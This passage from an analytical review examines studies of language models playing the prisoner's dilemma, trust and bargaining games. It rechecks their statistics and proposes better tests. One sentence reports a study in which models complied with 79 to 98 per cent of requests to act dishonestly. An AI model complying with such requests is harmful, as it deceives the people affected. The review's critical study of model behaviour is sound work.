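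The paper concludes that the models generally cooperate too much to stand in for people. Its results do show that these prompts failed to reproduce human play, but they are weak evidence that the models have a cooperative disposition:

- Cooperation was always "B" for blue, the first option listed, so a preference for the first option would look like cooperation.
- The prompt cast the model as a human, so the experiment tested how well it played a role.
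- Each model apparently played one 100-round game per condition, so the results don't show how much its play would vary from one game to the next.
- Qwen scored 300 points in both conditions, which is possible only if its partner cooperated in every round as well. It never faced a defection, so its play can't identify a strategy.

Phi may also have cooperated more in the shuffled condition because its opponent did. With these payoffs, a player earns three points each time its opponent cooperates and one point each time it defects itself. Phi scored 177 points while defecting 72 times in the fixed condition, and 248 while defecting 50 times in the shuffled one. If the scores and the cooperation rates describe the same agent, its opponent cooperated in 35 rounds of the first game and 66 of the second. Phi's increase in cooperation may therefore be unrelated to what the prompt said about changing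 partners.

### Twenty-five models in 38 games

Affonso provides the broadest evidence on whether a model's conduct in the prisoner's dilemma matches its conduct in other games. He tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, including auctions, coordination problems, bargaining and tests of trust and fairness. Sixteen of the models, most of them cheaper ones, played one another, themselves and fixed programs, with five trials for each combination. The other nine, all frontier models, played only fixed programs, with one trial each. In all, the models made 826,990 decisions.

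The models played quite similarly when the task was to compete, coordinate or anticipate others' reasoning, but they differed far more in how often they cooperated. Their competitiveness scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.38 and their coordination scores from 0.62 to 0.85. Affonso reports a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.06 for coordination and 0.11 for depth of strategic reasoning. The cooperation rates he lists for the 25 models give a coefficient of about 0.5.

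His headline figure, a 48-fold difference in cooperation, exaggerates the contrast because the divisor is GPT-5 Nano's cooperation rate of 1.5 per cent. Without that model, the difference is 11-fold. GPT-5 Mini cooperated 6.3 per cent of the time and GPT-4o Mini 50.3 per cent, so GPT-5 Mini defected less than twice as often (93.7 against 49.7 per cent), although he writes that it defected 33 times more often.

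The table gives cooperation rates and trust scores by developer. The trust score comes mainly from games in which a player can send points to a partner, the experimenter multiplies them, and the partner decides how much to return. The average cooperation rates are simple means of the individual models' rates and differ somewhat from the averages Affonso prints.

| Developer | Models | Cooperation, range (%) | Cooperation, average (%) | Trust score |
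|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 | 39.3–71.5 | 60.2 | 0.57 |
| OpenAI | 8 | 1.5–53.7 | 29.6 | 0.40 |
| Google | 6 | 8.3–56.8 | 35.3 | 0.44 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 31.0–36.6 | 33.8 | 0.41 |
| Meta | 1 | 19.9 | 19.9 | 0.59 |
| Mistral | 1 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 0.50 |
| Alibaba | 1 | 49.4 | 49.4 | 0.45 |

Affonso calls the developer the dominant predictor of cooperation, and it accounts for about 40 per cent of the variation between the 25 models' cooperation rates. But sorting the same models at random into groups of the same sizes would account for 25 per cent on average, and for 40 per cent or more more than one time in ten. Rates also vary widely among OpenAI's models and among Google's, so knowing a model's developer is little help in predicting its rate.

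The models' unequal opponents also affect the comparison. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 71.5 per cent of rounds and the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 in 39.8. Affonso attributes the difference to training that makes more capable models more cooperative. But Opus played only fixed programs, while Haiku also played models that often defected. After the first round, Opus was responding to a cooperative move 72 per cent of the time, and Haiku only 50 per cent. If Haiku had kept its own response rates but faced Opus's mix of moves, it would have cooperated in about 51 per cent of rounds after the first instead of 37, which would have closed nearly half the gap.

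### Does cooperation go with trust and fairness?

Results at the extremes suggest that cooperation in the iterated prisoner's dilemma predicts conduct in other tasks. GPT-5 Nano had the lowest scores for both cooperation and trust, while Claude Opus 4.5 had a cooperation rate of 70.4 per cent and the highest trust score. Anthropic's models also offered 40 to 50 per cent in the ultimatum game, and OpenAI's newest models offered less.

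Across the seven developers, however, cooperation and trust are almost unrelated, with a correlation of about 0.1. The correlation rises to about 0.8 without Meta's only model, Llama 3.3 70B, which cooperated less than any other developer's average but had the highest trust score in the table. Because one model changes the result this much, the correlation isn't a safe basis for predicting how a new model will behave.

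A strategy label can fail to predict a model's play even within the prisoner's dilemma. Pal and colleagues labelled Llama 3.3's strategy generous tit-for-tat and found that it cooperated in every round of their ten-round games. Affonso found that it cooperated in about 20 per cent of rounds, and did so more often after an opponent's defection (22.2 per cent) than after cooperation (14.3 per cent). The two experiments differed in prompts, opponents, temperature and the range of games, so each description could be accurate for its own setting, but neither would have predicted the other result.

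Affonso reports that models which cooperated more did not demand less in bargaining, and concludes that cooperation and aggressive bargaining are independent traits. Average demands ranged from 32 to 51 per cent of the total. He treats this range as narrow, but differences within it can determine whether players get anything. In the Nash demand game, two players each demand a share and get nothing if their demands add up to more than 100 per cent. Two players who each demand 51 per cent therefore get nothing, while two who each demand 32 per cent get what they asked for.

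A generous offer in the ultimatum game is also ambiguous evidence of fairness, because a selfish player may offer 40 per cent to avoid rejection. The dictator game, which Affonso also included, removes that motive by not letting the other player refuse, so it better tests whether cooperation predicts fairness.

A correlation between games could also come from how the experiment presents them. All 38 games used the same sequence of rules, history and question. A model that treats any prompt of this kind as an exercise in maximising points would score low on both cooperation and trust, even if it behaved differently in a conversation. Akata and colleagues had earlier found that their models did well in the prisoner's dilemma family but worse when they had to coordinate with a partner, so success in one game may not generalise to another.

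### Copies and correlated strangers

*Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Za, Panos and Čuhel, 2026), a study of seven frontier models and more than 200,000 decisions, found that the models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with theirs as with a correlated copy of themselves. Their cooperation depended on whether the other player was likely to make the same choice, rather than on whether it was the same model. Many experiments have a model play a copy of itself, and a high cooperation rate in those games may therefore not reflect loyalty to its own kind.

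A player can have a selfish reason to respond in this way. Suppose the other player will make the same choice with probability q in a single round with the standard payoffs. If the player treats its own choice as evidence about the other's, it expects 3q points from cooperating and 5(1 − q) + q, or 5 − 4q, from defecting. Cooperation is better when q is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. This reasoning is disputed because the player's choice doesn't *cause* the other player to do anything. But a model that reasons this way would cooperate with its copy even if it gave no weight to the copy's score.

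The result doesn't prove that the models reason like this. Being told that another player chooses similarly might also make a model friendlier, as similarity sometimes does among people. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by varying q around 71 per cent. A model that reasons from the correlation should change its choice near that value, and the value should shift when the payoffs change.

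*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) also examines similarity, using scores based on one of ten benchmarks or on no stated benchmark. The scores with no stated benchmark are a useful check on whether the number alone affects a model's play. If it does, telling a model that it resembles its opponent could change its strategy label.

Self-play is a poor substitute for games between people. Two copies of a model might have reason to think they will make the same choice, but two people in a laboratory usually don't. This difference in situation could make a model cooperate more than people do.

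### How well can play be predicted?

Za and colleagues also forecast a model's behaviour in held-back game scenarios after observing it in five to ten others. Their forecasts achieved an average R² of 0.51, and 0.70 at best, where R² is the share of the variation in the results that the forecasts account for. This is impressive for so few observations, but the errors are still large. The typical error is about 30 per cent smaller than it would be from always guessing the average when R² is 0.51, and about 45 per cent smaller when it is 0.70.

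The researchers also found that model families responded in opposite ways to the same instruction to be "rational". Forecasting a model's play therefore requires observing that model under similar instructions. A handful of varied scenarios can provide those observations, but a single strategy label doesn't show how the model responds when its instructions change.

### From games to negotiation and agent work

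A forecast for a held-back game doesn't establish how a model will negotiate a contract in ordinary language, or whether it will do its share of a job with other agents. Affonso lists negotiation in natural language as untested and asks whether the behaviour he measured carries over to interactions with real economic stakes. These open questions weaken his broader claim about every economic interaction the models mediate.

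The examples of agent work that he cites don't show that play in the game predicts conduct in other tasks. In one study of shopping agents, Claude Sonnet 4 chose one fitness tracker in 45 per cent of purchases and GPT-5.1 chose it in 6 per cent. This shows that changing the model can change what an agent does, but a preference for one product has no obvious connection with cooperation. In another study, models complied with 79 to 98 per cent of requests to act dishonestly, compared with 42 per cent for people. If models follow their users' instructions this readily, the instructions may matter more in a negotiation than how the model plays a game without them.

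To test directly whether a model's play in the game predicts its conduct in other tasks, researchers could label models by how they play, state in advance what each label predicts, and then have the same models negotiate prices in ordinary language. They could also give the models a shared task in which one agent can leave work for another. Each model should have the same instructions and face the same partners, and someone who doesn't know the labels should score its conduct.

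The label would have to predict conduct better than simpler information such as the model's developer or its behaviour in a few sample negotiations. Testing this would also require a fairly large set of models. With 25 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.4 to be statistically distinguishable from zero, and with seven it has to reach about 0.75.
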